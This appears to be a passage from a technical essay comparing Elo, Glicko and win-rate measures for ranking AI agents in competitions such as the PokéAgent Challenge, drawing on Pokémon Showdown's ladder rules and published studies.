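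Below 1100, a match adds more points than it removes. At 1050 the winner of an even match gains 32.5 points and the loser drops 17.5, so an agent that wins half its matches drifts upwards. Showdown does this to spread out weaker players, who would otherwise pile up at the floor. The floor also means they don't have to open a new account after a bad start. Both rules make sense for a ladder meant to keep people playing, but they weaken the link between rating gap and win chance at the bottom of the table.

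An account that plays no games in a day loses one rating point for every 50 points it has above 1400. If it plays one to five games, it loses one point for every 100 points above 1500, and if it plays more than five, it loses nothing. An idle agent rated 1900 in the popular formats therefore drops 10 points in a day, even though a program that has not changed is as strong as it was the day before.

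It is unclear how much of this applied in the PokéAgent Challenge. Karten and colleagues ran the competition on a "separate, modified Showdown server" and refer to "Showdown's version of Elo", but their account of the ratings gives no K-factor, floor or decay rule. We can't assume the public site's numbers applied, because the open-source server code has differed from them. The GitHub user Ads20000 reproduced that code in a 2018 script, *Calculate elo update*. The script has the same floor of 1000, but $K$ is 90 for winners and 10 for losers at the floor, 50 from 1200, and 40 only above 1350.

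The competition's schedule limits how much the uncertainty matters. According to the PokéAgent Challenge's published rules, the organisers reset the ratings before qualifying, and each of the two formats had a one-week qualifier. If the public decay rule applied, a team that stopped playing at 1700 lost at most 6 points a day. The K-factor matters more, because a value of 40 or 50 would produce 59 to 66 points of noise.

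### Agents that change

All this noise is wasted on a frozen agent. For an agent that changes, it buys something.

Suppose an agent has played 1,000 matches when its developers replace it with a version 200 points stronger, which then plays 40 matches against opponents of its new strength. Online Elo with $K = 40$ will raise the agent's rating by about 180 points over those 40 matches. A batch fit to all 1,040 matches will raise it by fewer than 10, because the old results outnumber the new ones. The organiser could rate the two versions separately, but only after learning of the replacement.

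The same calculation as before tells us how large $K$ should be. If an agent's strength wanders at random by about $s$ points per match, the rating also lags behind it, and the variance of the error in even matches becomes

$$V \approx 86.9\,K + \frac{347\,s^2}{K}.$$

The first term is noise and the second is lag. Their total is smallest when $K = 2s$, so $K = 40$ is best for an agent whose strength changes by about 20 points per match, a typical net change of 200 points over 100 matches. Few agents change that fast. A frozen agent has $s = 0$, so its best $K$ is as small as the schedule allows.

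Elo can also track true ratings that change over time. *Matrix concentration inequalities for time-inhomogeneous Markov chains* (2026) proves this under certain conditions, including that the true ratings and the pairings evolve independently of the match results. This excludes some real cases, such as when a team rewrites its agent because it has been losing.

Several people have tried to get the benefits of both a large and a small $K$ by adjusting it as results come in. In the master's thesis *Predicting sports outcomes*, Rochet (2026) tested fourteen such schemes on simulated leagues in which players' skill stayed constant, drifted, jumped or oscillated, and on EuroLeague basketball results. Some schemes raised $K$ when predictions kept missing in the same direction, and others replayed past results to find the $K$ that would have worked best. A few did well in particular scenarios, but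 their results were so unstable that Rochet recommends a well-calibrated constant $K$.

A rating that gives old results less weight also gives latecomers a chance, which is why the PokéAgent organisers reserved two qualifying places for the leaders by Elo. Showdown had moved to Elo for a related reason. In *Elo Hell-o*, scalarmotion explains that the site used to rank players by an estimate derived from Glicko-2, a successor to Glicko. The ratings of busy players barely moved after many games, so some abandoned their accounts and started new ones in the hope of a better run. A loss could even raise a player's score. Under Elo, ten wins have roughly the same effect on an account with 100 battles as on a new one.

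This argument for Elo is about incentives, and it has a weakness in competitions, where a team can keep playing until its agent's rating reaches a lucky peak and then stop. Daily rating decay discourages this over months, but hardly at all over a week.

Elo also needs very little computation and storage. Each update evaluates the expected-score formula once and changes two stored ratings, whether the site has fifty agents or half a million players. A contestant can check the arithmetic by hand. The saving is small for a tournament that already stores its whole record.

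### Prediction when Bradley-Terry is wrong

If a single strength per player does not describe a game, we might expect Elo to predict badly and more flexible methods to do better. Tang, Wang and Jin (2025) tested this in *Is Elo Rating Reliable?* on eight sets of real results. Seven came from games played by people, and the eighth was 1.49 million Chatbot Arena votes on language models.

They first checked whether the Bradley-Terry model fits. For most of the games, they fitted ratings to a random half of the matches and tested whether adding those ratings improved a Bradley-Terry fit to the other half. If the model were true, the extra ratings would add nothing. For the Arena votes and the card game Hearthstone, where the same contestants meet many times, they instead added terms that can describe cycles. The test rejected the model on all eight sets. Rejection alone reveals little about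 the size of the misfit, because even a tiny deviation is detectable with a million matches.

They then used five methods to predict each match from the earlier ones. Each method's score is the average of $-\ln q$, where $q$ is the probability it gave to the actual result. Lower is better, and always predicting 50% scores 0.693. The table below omits Glicko, which scored close to Elo throughout. TrueSkill, like Glicko, gives each rating an error bar, and it uses the normal curve. Elo2k gives each player eight numbers instead of one and can represent cycles. The pairwise method predicts from the two players' past results against each other.

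| Data | Matches per player | Elo | TrueSkill | Elo2k | Pairwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCraft | 39 | 0.5713 | 0.5828 | 0.5832 | 0.6753 |
| Renju | 50 | 0.6039 | 0.5995 | 0.6109 | 0.6688 |
| Tennis | 53 | 0.6242 | 0.6209 | 0.6365 | 0.6820 |
| Go | 60 | 0.6443 | 0.6321 | 0.6372 | – |
| Chess | 125 | 0.6391 | 0.6308 | 0.6387 | – |
| Scrabble | 201 | 0.6730 | 0.6756 | 0.6787 | 0.6894 |
| Hearthstone decks | 4,626 | 0.6898 | 0.6894 | 0.6847 | 0.6853 |
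| Chatbot Arena | 23,157 | 0.6607 | 0.6611 | 0.6611 | 0.6619 |

Tang and colleagues conclude that Elo and its relatives beat the more complex methods on the first six datasets. That holds for the family, but plain Elo lost to Elo2k on Go and, narrowly, on chess. The margins are also small. On tennis, where Elo had its largest lead over Elo2k, the typical probability given to the actual result was 53.6% for Elo and 52.9% for Elo2k.

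The explanation starts from the fact that Elo updates its ratings by gradient steps. A method's total loss has two parts. The first is the loss of the best fixed ratings chosen after seeing all the results, which measures how badly the model fits. The second, called regret, is the extra loss from having to learn while predicting. Because Elo's loss function is convex, a standard theorem limits its regret even if an adversary picks the results. With $N$ players and $T$ matches, the average regret per match is at most a constant times $\sqrt{N/T}$ if the step size shrinks over time. Elo2k has no such guarantee because its loss is not convex, and the pairwise method has to learn roughly $N^2/2$ separate win rates.

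The guarantee is weaker than it sounds. With Tang and colleagues' constants, the limit is about $21\sqrt{N/T}$. For the chess data that is 2.7, about four times the loss of a coin toss, so the theorem can't explain Elo's good results there. It also compares Elo with the best *fixed* ratings, so it doesn't show how well Elo follows players whose strength changes.

The experiments support the explanation better. Tang and colleagues simulated games where the better player is always the favourite but the Bradley-Terry model does not hold, using 100,000 matches each time. Elo predicted best with 1,000 players, who had about 200 matches each, but with 100 players and 2,000 matches each, the flexible methods had enough data to overtake it. In the real data, they overtook Elo near $T/N = 1000$, which is also 2,000 matches per player. When the simulated players changed over time and met opponents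 of similar rank, Elo still predicted reasonably well, but Elo2k did much worse.

Agent tournaments often lie on the dense side of that line. Ananda Kumar's had 24,500 games per agent. In Tang and colleagues' tests, Elo2k predicted better than Elo on results from AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft project, which covered 888 agents with about 1,800 matches each. But more data does not always favour the flexible method. Chatbot Arena has the most votes per contestant of any set in the table, yet Elo2k predicted no better than Elo there, because one strength per model already describes those votes almost as well as eight numbers do.

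The study provides limited evidence about ranking agents for two reasons. Its Elo used a step size that was tuned for each data set and shrank as matches accumulated, unlike the fixed $K$ of a public ladder. It also compared only online methods, so it shows that a simple online rating can beat a complicated one, but not how Elo compares with a batch Bradley-Terry fit.

Good prediction does not guarantee a good ranking either. Tang and colleagues constructed a game with five players in which player 2 beats player 3 in 60% of matches and does at least as well as player 3 against everyone else. Player 3 played only player 5, the weakest, and won 99% of those matches, which put its rating about 800 points above player 5's. Player 2 played only players 1 and 4, and its rating was only about 150 points above player 5's. Player 3 therefore ranked far above player 2, and their bootstrap intervals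 from 10,000 simulated matches were far apart. A Bradley-Terry fit gives the same wrong ranking, so the problem is not specific to Elo.

### Reducing the noise

The simplest way to reduce the noise is to use a smaller $K$. At $K = 4$ the ratings have a standard deviation of 19 points, but a newcomer 200 points stronger than its starting rating would still be 47 points short after 250 even matches. At $K = 10$ it would be 5 points short, but the standard deviation would be 29 points, compared with 22 for a batch fit to the same matches. If contestants play rarely, small steps can also keep their ratings from ever converging. Szczecinski found that over six years of FIFA's ranking of men's national football teams, which uses Elo, the ratings of the vast majority of teams had not converged.

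An organiser can avoid choosing a fixed $K$ by shrinking it as matches accumulate. If an agent's $K$ after its $n$th even match is $695/n$, its rating becomes a plain average of the evidence and reaches the precision of a batch fit. The organiser has to cap the first few steps, which would otherwise be enormous, and count each agent's matches separately. Tang and colleagues instead used one shrinking step for all players. In their theorem's version, the step for fifty agents after 612,500 games is equivalent to a $K$ of about 1.6, and an agent that entered then would need some 300 even matches to halve the error in its starting rating. An agent that changed late would have the same trouble, so shrinking $K$ gives up Elo's main advantage.

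Averaging Elo ratings over time works surprisingly well. The noise in successive ratings is correlated, and a larger $K$ makes it larger but shorter-lived. In the small-step calculation these two effects cancel exactly, so the average over $n$ matches between equally strong agents has a standard error of $347/\sqrt{n}$ for any $K$, like a batch fit. Olesker-Taylor and Zanetti prove that, for agents of fixed strength, averaged Elo ratings come as close to the truth as the best batch methods, up to a logarithmic factor, if the average leaves out an initial period and the step is small enough for the number of matches. Averaging does not remove the bias from a large fixed $K$, such as the 10 extra points in a 200-point gap.

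Some leaderboards for AI systems instead average Elo ratings over shuffled match orders, as Chatbot Arena did before it adopted Bradley-Terry. *Auto-Research Arena* (2026), which compares agents that do research on language models, runs online Elo with $K = 32$ through 4,000 random orders and publishes the mean final ratings. *HumorRank* does the same with 10,800 matches and reports a standard deviation across orders of less than 38 points. It calls this small compared with the spread of more than 200 points between its models. That is fair for comparing models at the top and bottom of the table, but not models ranked next to each other.

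Shuffling does not remove luck in the matches themselves, so the spread across shuffles is not an error bar for the agent's strength. Shuffling also doesn't correct for having too few matches. With $K = 32$, ten even matches move an agent's rating less than two fifths of the way from its starting value to its true value in every shuffle, so agents with few matches will look more alike than they are.

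For frozen agents, there is little reason to prefer shuffling to a batch fit, since shuffling takes thousands of passes through the data to reach nearly the same ratings. For agents that change, shuffling discards the order of the matches, which online Elo was meant to use. Tang and colleagues ran Elo on the chess games in 100 random orders and found that the ratings from the true order were a clear outlier, a result with a 1% chance of arising if the order carried no information.

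## The case for Glicko

With a fixed K-factor, Elo changes a rating based on five matches as much as one based on five thousand after an equally surprising result. The statistician Mark Glickman calls this the fundamental weakness of Elo's system in *The Glicko-2 System for Rating Players in Head-to-Head Competition* (2000). He had built an alternative, Glicko, in the mid-1990s. It stores an error bar with each rating and uses it to determine how much the rating changes.

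*Lichess ratings are not Glicko-2*, an article about the chess site's ratings, quotes an example from Glickman. Two players are both rated 1700, and the first beats the second. Under the US Chess Federation's version of Elo, the winner gains 16 points and the loser drops 16. But suppose the winner has just returned after many years away and the loser plays every weekend. The winner's rating should then change more than the loser's, because it may be far off. The loser's rating is based on many recent games, and one loss to someone of unknown strength is little reason to change it.

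### The rating deviation

The error bar is the rating deviation (RD), the standard error of the rating in Elo points. If an agent is rated 1850 with an RD of 50, we can be about 95% confident that its true strength is between 1750 and 1950. A large RD means that the agent's strength is still uncertain after the matches so far, not that the agent plays erratically. Even a program that plays exactly the same way every day starts with a large RD.

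Glicko gives each agent a rating and a rating deviation (RD), which makes ranking harder. Antar, who wrote *Everything You Ever Wanted to Know About Ratings* for the Pokémon site Smogon, compares a player rated 1600 with an RD of 100 and another rated 1575 with an RD of 50. The second player is more likely to be above 1500 (93% against 84%). Showdown once ranked players by roughly their rating minus 1.4 RDs, a cautious estimate that a player's true strength has about a 92% chance of exceeding. This gives 1460 for the first player and 1505 for the second, which reverses their order.

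### Rating one period

Glicko processes matches in batches called rating periods. An agent starts a period with rating $r$ and deviation $RD$, and plays opponents with ratings $r_j$ and deviations $RD_j$, scoring $s_j$ against each. The formulas, as restated by Glickman, in *Glicko-Boost*, a later extension of the system, use the constant $q = \ln 10/400 \approx 0.00576$, which converts Elo points to natural units. The first step is to discount each opponent by how uncertain its rating is:

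$$g(RD_j) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + 3q^2 RD_j^2/\pi^2}}, \qquad E_j = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-g(RD_j)(r - r_j)/400}}.$$

The weight $g$ is 1 for an opponent whose rating is known exactly, 0.95 at an RD of 100 and 0.72 at an RD of 300. It pulls the expected score towards one half, because a 1700 opponent with a large RD might really be a 1400 or a 2000. The agent's new deviation and rating are then

$$\frac{1}{RD'^2} = \frac{1}{RD^2} + q^2\sum_j g(RD_j)^2 E_j(1 - E_j), \qquad r' = r + q\,RD'^2 \sum_j g(RD_j)(s_j - E_j).$$

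The first equation adds up information. Its last term is the same $p(1-p)$ per match that determines the error bar of a Bradley-Terry fit, reduced when the opponent's rating is uncertain. The second equation is an Elo update with $q\,RD'^2$ in place of $K$.

In an example with numbers from *Glicko*, a software package manual on HexDocs, an agent rated 1500 with an RD of 200 plays three matches in one period.

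| Opponent (RD) | Result | $g$ | Expected score | Information | Rating change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1400 (30) | win | 0.995 | 0.639 | 0.228 | +47 |
| 1550 (100) | loss | 0.953 | 0.432 | 0.223 | −54 |
| 1700 (300) | loss | 0.724 | 0.303 | 0.111 | −29 |

The information column sums to 0.562, which lowers the RD from 200 to 151. The rating falls by 36 points to 1464. The match against the 1700 opponent contributes half as much information as either of the others, mostly because that opponent's rating is so uncertain.

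Under Glicko, the winner's gain need not equal the loser's loss. *Rating System For Competitor*, X-Act's proposal for an earlier Pokémon ladder, gives an example in which Albert and Ben are both rated 1500, with rating deviations (RDs) of 200 and 50. If Albert wins, he gains 86 points and Ben loses 6.

Between periods the RD grows, because a player may have improved or declined in the meantime:

$$RD_{\text{new}} = \sqrt{RD^2 + c^2},$$

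with a ceiling of 350 in the original system. The constant $c$ states how far a player's strength typically wanders in one period. Organisers tune it to their players. The defaults in R Documentation's *glicko*, for a widely used statistics package, are roughly optimised for human chess results: new players start at 2200 with an RD of 300, and $c$ is 15.

### Why the steps shrink

The update is an approximate Bayesian calculation. The agent's strength starts the period with a normal distribution with mean $r$ and standard deviation $RD$. The matches contribute a Bradley-Terry likelihood, averaged over the uncertainty in the opponents' ratings. Finding the peak of the combined distribution exactly would take repeated steps, but Glicko takes a single step of Newton's method, which divides the slope of a curve by its curvature to estimate where the peak lies. The slope at the old rating is $q\sum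 g(s-E)$ and the curvature is $1/RD'^2$, so the step is the formula for $r'$. *Parameter Estimation in Large Dynamic Paired Comparison Experiments* (Glickman, 1999) presented this "non-iterative algorithm" for organisations with tens of thousands of players, for whom a full fit was then too slow to run regularly. *Rating competitors in games with strength-dependent tie probabilities* (2025) uses the same single step in a newer chess rating system, where the chance of a draw depends on the players' strength.

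For a frozen agent, the honest choice is $c = 0$. Suppose its matches are even and its opponents' ratings are well known. Each match then adds $q^2/4$ to $1/RD^2$, and after $n$ matches

$$RD_n = \frac{347}{\sqrt{n + n_0}}, \qquad K_n = \frac{695}{n + n_0}, \qquad n_0 = \frac{4}{q^2 RD_0^2}.$$

The starting deviation $RD_0$ acts like $n_0$ imaginary even matches, half won and half lost, against opponents at the starting rating. An $RD_0$ of 350 is equivalent to one such match, and an $RD_0$ of 130 to seven. Apart from these imaginary matches, Glicko's updates follow the same shrinking schedule, $K = 695/n$, that turns Elo into a plain average of the evidence, but Glicko automatically keeps a separate count for each agent. The table uses an $RD_0$ of 130.

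| Even matches | RD | Effective $K$ | Standard error of a batch fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 84 | 41 | 110 |
| 50 | 46 | 12 | 49 |
| 100 | 34 | 6.5 | 35 |
| 186 | 25 | 3.6 | 25 |
| 1,000 | 11 | 0.7 | 11 |
| 10,000 | 3.5 | 0.07 | 3.5 |

Early on, the RD is below the batch fit's standard error because the imaginary matches count as evidence. After a few hundred matches the two columns agree.

### A live rating that settles

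Glicko suits a leaderboard that updates while matches are still coming in better than Elo does. With Elo, the organiser has to trade speed against stability, whereas Glicko starts with an effective $K$ of about 85 and lowers it to about 4 by the time the rating is accurate. If a newcomer is 200 points stronger than its starting rating, Elo at $K = 4$ still rates it 47 points too low after 250 even matches. Glicko rates it only about 5 points too low, with slightly less noise, even with the minimum that Showdown sets for its RDs.

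Glicko's other advantage is that it always gives every agent an error bar, however many matches the agent has played. From a starting RD of 130, a slow language-model agent has an RD of about 67 after 20 matches, and a fast trained agent has one of about 28 after 150. Elo would give both agents ratings without error bars. Karten and colleagues prefer Glicko-1, the original Glicko system, to raw Elo for agents, particularly when sample sizes vary.

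The best direct test of how well the ratings predict results uses games between human Go players. In *Whole-History Rating*, Coulom tuned several systems on 726,648 games from the KGS Go server, then used each to predict the winners of 2.3 million later games. The server pairs players of similar strength, so every system's success rate is close to 50%.

| Method | Correct predictions | Time on the tuning games |
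|---|---|---|
| Elo, $K = 20$ | 55.12% | 0.4 s |
| Glicko | 55.52% | 0.7 s |
| Batch Bradley-Terry | 55.67% | 89 s |
| Whole-History Rating | 55.79% | 252 s |

Whole-History Rating is a batch fit in which each player's strength may change from day to day. A difference of 0.09 percentage points is enough for 95% confidence, so Glicko clearly beat Elo with almost no extra computing time, and the batch methods beat Glicko by a smaller margin. Coulom was surprised that a batch fit with fixed strengths beat Glicko, because many players on the server were beginners who improved greatly over the 2.5 years of the test. The fixed-strength fit should suit frozen agents even better, since their strength doesn't change. Glicko's time saving also matters less when there are few agents.

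### Pokémon Showdown's floor

Pokémon Showdown's Glicko settings were made for human players. According to Pokémon Showdown, a new account starts at 1500 with an RD of 130, the rating period is 24 hours, the RD stays between 25 and 130, and $c$ is 6.6775026092. With this $c$, an inactive player's RD rises from 25 to 130 in exactly one year, since $25^2 + 365c^2 = 130^2$. Karten and colleagues used the standard Showdown implementation of Glicko-1, so these settings probably applied to the PokéAgent Challenge.

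A floor on RD is useful because, as X-Act notes, a very low RD leaves a rating almost unchanged even when the player starts to win or lose a lot. Lichess also keeps a floor, but its developers lowered it because the higher one tempted some active players to stop playing after a winning streak to protect their rating.

For a frozen agent, the RD floor of 25 stops the rating from becoming more precise as matches accumulate. As the table above shows, an agent starting at an RD of 130 reaches the floor after roughly 190 even matches. An agent that wins 90% of its matches takes about 520, because each match gives less information. After that, thirteen even matches a day are enough to cancel the daily growth in RD and keep it at 25. The effective $K$ then stays at $q \times 25^2 \approx 3.6$. By the variance formula for online Elo ($86.9K$), the rating keeps fluctuating around its true value with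 a standard deviation of about 18 points, however many matches follow.

Glicko's standard deviation of about 18 points is far smaller than Elo's 59 at $K = 40$. If A's true lead over B is the 63 points of the batch fit, the Glicko table will put B ahead less than 1% of the time, compared with more than a fifth for the Elo table. But a batch fit reaches a standard error of 18 points after about 370 even matches and keeps improving with more. Further matches don't make Glicko's rating more precise unless the agent plays so many a day that the daily batch averages out some of the luck. At 500 even matches a day, Glicko's standard deviation is about 12.

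The floor also makes RD an inaccurate error bar. After a few hundred close matches, an agent's RD is 25, whether it has played 250 matches or 25,000. The PokéAgent minimum of 250 battles is already past the point where an evenly matched agent's RD stops falling. An RD of 25 overstates the remaining noise, because the formula allows for a drift in strength that a frozen agent does not have.

Idle agents have the opposite problem. A program that sits out for three months returns with an RD of 68, although it hasn't changed. A reply to *Everything You Ever Wanted to Know About Ratings* also reports two faults in Showdown's code. The code increased RD only for players with no matches that day, whereas Glicko increases it for everyone. The code didn't enforce the ceiling of 130 for idle players either, so their RDs could rise without limit. The reply's author had submitted a correction. The first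 fault is harmless or even helpful for frozen agents that play daily, because their RDs don't need to grow.

### Does Glicko converge to the batch answer?

Besides low noise, Karten and colleagues claim that Glicko-1 has "convergence guarantees matching batch MLE" (maximum likelihood estimation), and they recommend it for live leaderboards for that reason. They give no proof, and the claim cannot hold under Showdown's settings, because the rating keeps fluctuating while the error of the batch fit keeps shrinking. Any $c$ above zero has a similar effect, even without a floor on the RD, because growth in the RD eventually balances the information from new matches.

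The claim is closer to true for a version with $c = 0$ and no floor. Each rating is then close to a running average of all the evidence, and at the batch ratings the expected changes cancel, as they do for Elo. Even so, Glicko approaches the batch answer at the batch fit's speed only if the field is well mixed. Coulom explains that this is because Glicko keeps one value and one variance per player and ignores the correlations between players. If two newcomers play many matches against each other and one of them then plays established opponents, those later results should move both newcomers' ratings, but Glicko moves only the rating of the one that played.

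A larger example shows how large the resulting error can be. Suppose twenty frozen agents form two groups of ten. Agents within a group are equally strong, one group is 200 points stronger than the other, and only one match in twenty is between the groups. All start at 1500 with an RD of 130. Matches within a group give no information about the gap between the groups, but they shrink every agent's RD, which makes the rating updates from matches between the groups smaller. By a small-step calculation, the missing part of the gap after $n$ matches per agent is about $200 \times (7/(n+7))^{0.1}$. After 10,000 matches each, nearly 100 of the 200 points are still missing, although every RD is 3.5. A batch fit would use the 5,000 matches between the groups directly and measure the gap to within about 5 points.

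Showdown's floor prevents exact convergence, but it helps here by keeping the ratings from freezing too early. With $K$ held at 3.6, the missing part halves about every 1,300 matches per agent, so it has practically vanished by 10,000.

Karten and colleagues found that Glicko-1 ranked the agents in their matches much as Bradley-Terry did. This is useful evidence about Glicko on one well-connected field, but the two methods might not agree as closely under another schedule.

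### A day's matches at once

Rating periods cause a separate error because the update uses each opponent's rating from the start of the period. If A, B and C play their whole round robin in one day, all starting at 1500 with RDs of 130, A's 135 wins out of 200 take it to 1626, while B finishes at 1536 and C at 1338. The gaps are 90 and 198 points, compared with 63 and 138 in the batch fit. All three have RDs of 26, far too small for errors of that size. The ratings are too spread out because A gets credit for beating opponents rated 1500, although the same day's results show that C is much weaker. If the same results came in again the next day, the gaps would narrow to 72 and 159.

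The error shrinks as the field grows, because errors in many opponents' ratings average out, and it matters little once ratings have settled. It matters most on the first day after a reset, such as the one before the PokéAgent qualifier. If the baselines' ratings went back to 1500 too, beating the strongest baseline that day counted no more than beating the weakest.

A single Newton step can also fall short. Suppose an agent is truly 400 points stronger than a field whose ratings have settled at 1500. It enters at 1500, plays 500 matches on its first day and wins 91% of them. It ends the day at 1780, not 1900, with its RD already at the floor of 25, and another such day takes it only to 1836. Even a perfect record would have added at most 347 points on the first day, because the step is computed from the slope at 1500, where the expected-score curve is steepest. Huge numbers of matches and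 starting ratings that are far wrong are both much more common with trained agents than with people. A starting RD of 130 implies that 95% of newcomers belong between 1240 and 1760, which is a reasonable guess for human entrants but a poor one for a field that includes both random players and strong trained agents.

Glicko-Boost, which Glickman entered in a chess-prediction contest, adds a second pass because Glicko holds opponents' ratings fixed during a rating period. It updates everyone once, then updates the starting ratings again using the opponents' new ratings and RDs. In his worked example, a player who starts at 2255 and does very badly falls to 2051 in the first pass but only to 2075 in the second, because some opponents' ratings had risen. With only two or three agents, the second pass can overcorrect, since each opponent's new rating already reflects its matches against the agent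 being rated.

An organiser can also shorten the period to a single match, as Lichess does. *Lichess ratings are not Glicko-2* criticises this as a departure from Glickman's design. It removes the errors of the daily batch but makes the order of matches matter again, though less as the rating updates get smaller. As a compromise, Showdown used to compute provisional ratings after each battle and replace them at the end of the period. Antar warns that the resulting jump in ratings can confuse players. This isn't a problem for frozen agents, but a tournament that can wait until the end of the day can usually run a batch fit instead.

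### Volatility

Glicko's constant $c$ is the same for every player. Glickman's paper *Dynamic paired comparison models with stochastic variances* points out that models with a fixed variance do not allow for sudden changes in ability. Glicko-2 therefore replaces $c$ with a third number for each player, the volatility. When a player's results are more surprising than expected given the RD, the volatility rises, the RD grows faster and the next rating changes are larger. When the results become consistent, all three decrease again.

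X-Act left volatility out of his Pokémon ladder because the game involves so much luck that practically nobody is consistent. Showdown replaced Glicko-2 with Elo, partly because of a fault in its code that inflated ratings, according to scalarmotion.

A frozen agent's strength does not change, so its volatility should be zero. A run of luck can only push the estimate above that, which adds noise. A change of opponents can do the same if the agent does unusually well or badly against a particular style, because the update would treat the odd results as a change in the agent's strength.

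Glicko-Boost uses a simpler version of the same idea. If a player's score in a period is more than 1.96 standard errors above expectation, the system raises the player's RD and rates the period again. An agent whose rating is accurate will still get this boost by luck in about one period in forty. In Glickman's example, a player rated 2075 scores 5½ out of 6 against opponents rated around 2270, and the boost lifts the final rating from 2265 to 2330. The extra 65 points are a fair correction for someone who has improved that much since the last tournament. They could also be right for a hosted language model that its provider has replaced without notice, which is the one case among AI agents where there is a real change for volatility to detect.

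## The case for expected win rates

Readers who don't know the Glicko scale can understand a 75% chance of winning more easily than a rating of 1850, so many leaderboards convert ratings back into percentages. But at least four different percentages are called win rates, and they can differ by more than twenty percentage points for the same agent.

### Four percentages with one name

The raw win rate is an agent's wins divided by its matches, so it depends on which opponents the agent played. In the earlier ladder example, D had a higher raw win rate than A because D had played only C, the weakest agent.

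The field win rate removes the effect of the schedule. The organiser fits a Bradley-Terry model, works out agent $i$'s chance $p_{ij}$ against each of the other $n-1$ agents, and averages these chances with equal weight:

$$F_i = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j \neq i} p_{ij}.$$

eLynah's *KRACH Ratings for D1 College Hockey (2013-2014)*, a Bradley-Terry ranking of American college ice hockey teams, lists this figure as the Round-Robin Winning Percentage. It is the share of games a team would expect to win if it played every other team equally often.

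The win rate against a fixed baseline compares all agents by their results against one opponent, such as C. GXE, the Glicko X-Act Estimate, is Glicko's predicted chance of winning against an imaginary opponent who represents a random player on the ladder.

GXE needs Glicko ratings, but the match record of A, B, C and D is enough for the other three figures.

| | Raw win rate | Field win rate | Win rate against C |
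|---|---|---|---|
| A | 67.5% | 62.1% | 75% |
| B | 55.0% | 50.8% | 70% |
| C | 26.7% | 26.7% | – |
| D | 75.0% | 60.4% | 75% |

D comes first by raw win rate, second by field win rate and level with A against the baseline. C's raw and field win rates are equal because C played each of the others 100 times. In a full round robin, where each pair plays $N$ matches, the two rates are equal for every agent. Bradley-Terry fitting makes expected wins equal actual wins, so $W_i = N\sum_j p_{ij} = N(n-1)F_i$, where $N(n-1)$ is the number of matches each agent played. The organiser can therefore calculate field win rates from the results without fitting a model.

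The earlier argument about round robins applies to predicted win probabilities under any schedule, so the field win rate always puts agents in the same order as the Bradley-Terry ratings used to compute it. Their agreement is therefore not independent evidence that the order is correct.

### What a percentage is good for

The first argument for percentages is that people understand them. In *GXE (GLIXARE)*, X-Act (2009) proposed GXE to the Pokémon forum Smogon and for a while wanted to print it as a whole number between 0 and 2000. Another forum member objected that most players would never find out what 1723 meant. If their rating were 87.15%, they would ask "87.15% of what?" and remember the answer after hearing it once. The discussion also covered the obvious misreading that new players would take the figure for their percentage of wins so far.

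The second argument is that matchmaking pushes everyone's raw win rate towards 50% by pairing players of similar strength. In *WCAO*, Zarel, who created Pokémon Showdown, writes that only players near the top of the site's ladder should win much more than half of their battles. Two players with Glicko ratings of 1500 and 1900 could both win half of their matches against opponents of similar strength, but their GXEs would be 50% and 89%. A reply to Zarel calls GXE a drop-in substitute for the win rate that everyone intuitively wants to use, because it estimates what that rate would be without matchmaking.

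Unlike ratings, percentages also work for perfect records. For the earlier agent with 100 wins out of 100, the organiser's choice of invented evidence moved the rating by about 120 points, but it moves the chance of beating an average opponent only from 99.0% to 99.5%. eLynah leaves out the invented evidence. Where the fit would put one team infinitely far above another, the site gives the stronger team a 100% chance, and where the results give no basis for comparing two teams, it gives each 50%. It can then average over the field and rank everyone as usual.

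### X-Act's formula

X-Act wanted to replace the conservative rating estimate used by Shoddy Battle, a Pokémon simulator of the time. The estimate subtracted four times the RD from a player's rating, a penalty for uncertainty so large that a strong player with few games ranked below mediocre regulars.

Glickman had already published a formula for the chance that one player beats another when both ratings are uncertain. For a player with rating $R$ and deviation $RD$ and an opponent with $R_0$ and $RD_0$, it is

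$$P = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(R - R_0)/(400\,s)}}, \qquad s = \sqrt{1 + k\,(RD^2 + RD_0^2)}, \qquad k = \frac{3(\ln 10)^2}{(400\pi)^2} \approx 0.00001007.$$

If both ratings are exact, $s$ is 1 and this is the ordinary expected score. Uncertainty in either rating increases $s$, which shrinks the lead, as the weight $g$ does in Glicko's updates. The squares of the two deviations are added, as the variances of independent errors are.

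To give each player a single number, X-Act had to measure everyone against the same opponent, and chose a player rated 1500 with an RD of 350, the values a newcomer started with. X-Act reasoned that such a player might be the best on the ladder, the worst or anything in between, and could therefore represent a random opponent. GXE is $P$ with $R_0 = 1500$ and $RD_0 = 350$. The original rule also set GXE to zero for anyone whose RD was above 100, though the forum preferred to label such players "provisional".

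The top player in X-Act's test was rated 1991 with an RD of 52. The squared deviations sum to about 125,300, so $s$ is 1.504. Dividing the player's 491-point lead over the imaginary opponent by $s$ reduces it to 327 points, which gives a GXE of 86.8%.

The test involved 250 simulated players, each with a rating and an RD. X-Act used Glickman's formula to calculate each player's chance of beating every other player, and called the average of those chances the player's true rating. GXE nearly reproduced the order of the true ratings. Among the top fifty, it swapped only the players in 45th and 46th place, whose true ratings were 69.40% and 69.38%. The conservative estimate ranked the true 10th player 36th. GXE's percentages were slightly too high, by 0.5 percentage points for the best player and 2.0 for the fiftieth.

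This is good evidence that one calculation against an imaginary opponent can replace 249 calculations. But the simulated players never fought any battles, and both sides of the comparison came from the same formula applied to the same ratings, so the test could not have revealed an error in the ratings or in Glicko's predictions.

### A different opponent

The imaginary opponent's RD can also represent the spread of strengths in a field of opponents. Averaging the expected score over opponents whose strengths vary around 1500 flattens the curve just as uncertainty about one opponent's strength does. The documentation of onix, a Python package that calculates GXE, accordingly says that this RD should match the width of the ladder's rating distribution.

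According to Zarel, Pokémon Showdown uses an opponent rated 1500±130. The 130 is the site's starting RD for new accounts. The site's published figures are consistent with this. One ladder table lists a player rated 1897±57 with a GXE of 88.9%, which matches the formula with an opponent RD of 130. An RD of 350 would give 82.0%.

A smaller opponent RD raises the GXE of every player rated above 1500. The table applies three versions to X-Act's top player.

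| Imaginary opponent | Lead that counts | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 1500±350, X-Act's original | 327 | 86.8% |
| 1500±130, Showdown's GXE | 449 | 93.0% |
| 1500±0, WCAO | 485 | 94.2% |

The same player's chance of losing is 13.2% in the first row and 7.0% in the second, so a GXE from the Shoddy Battle era is not comparable with one from Showdown.

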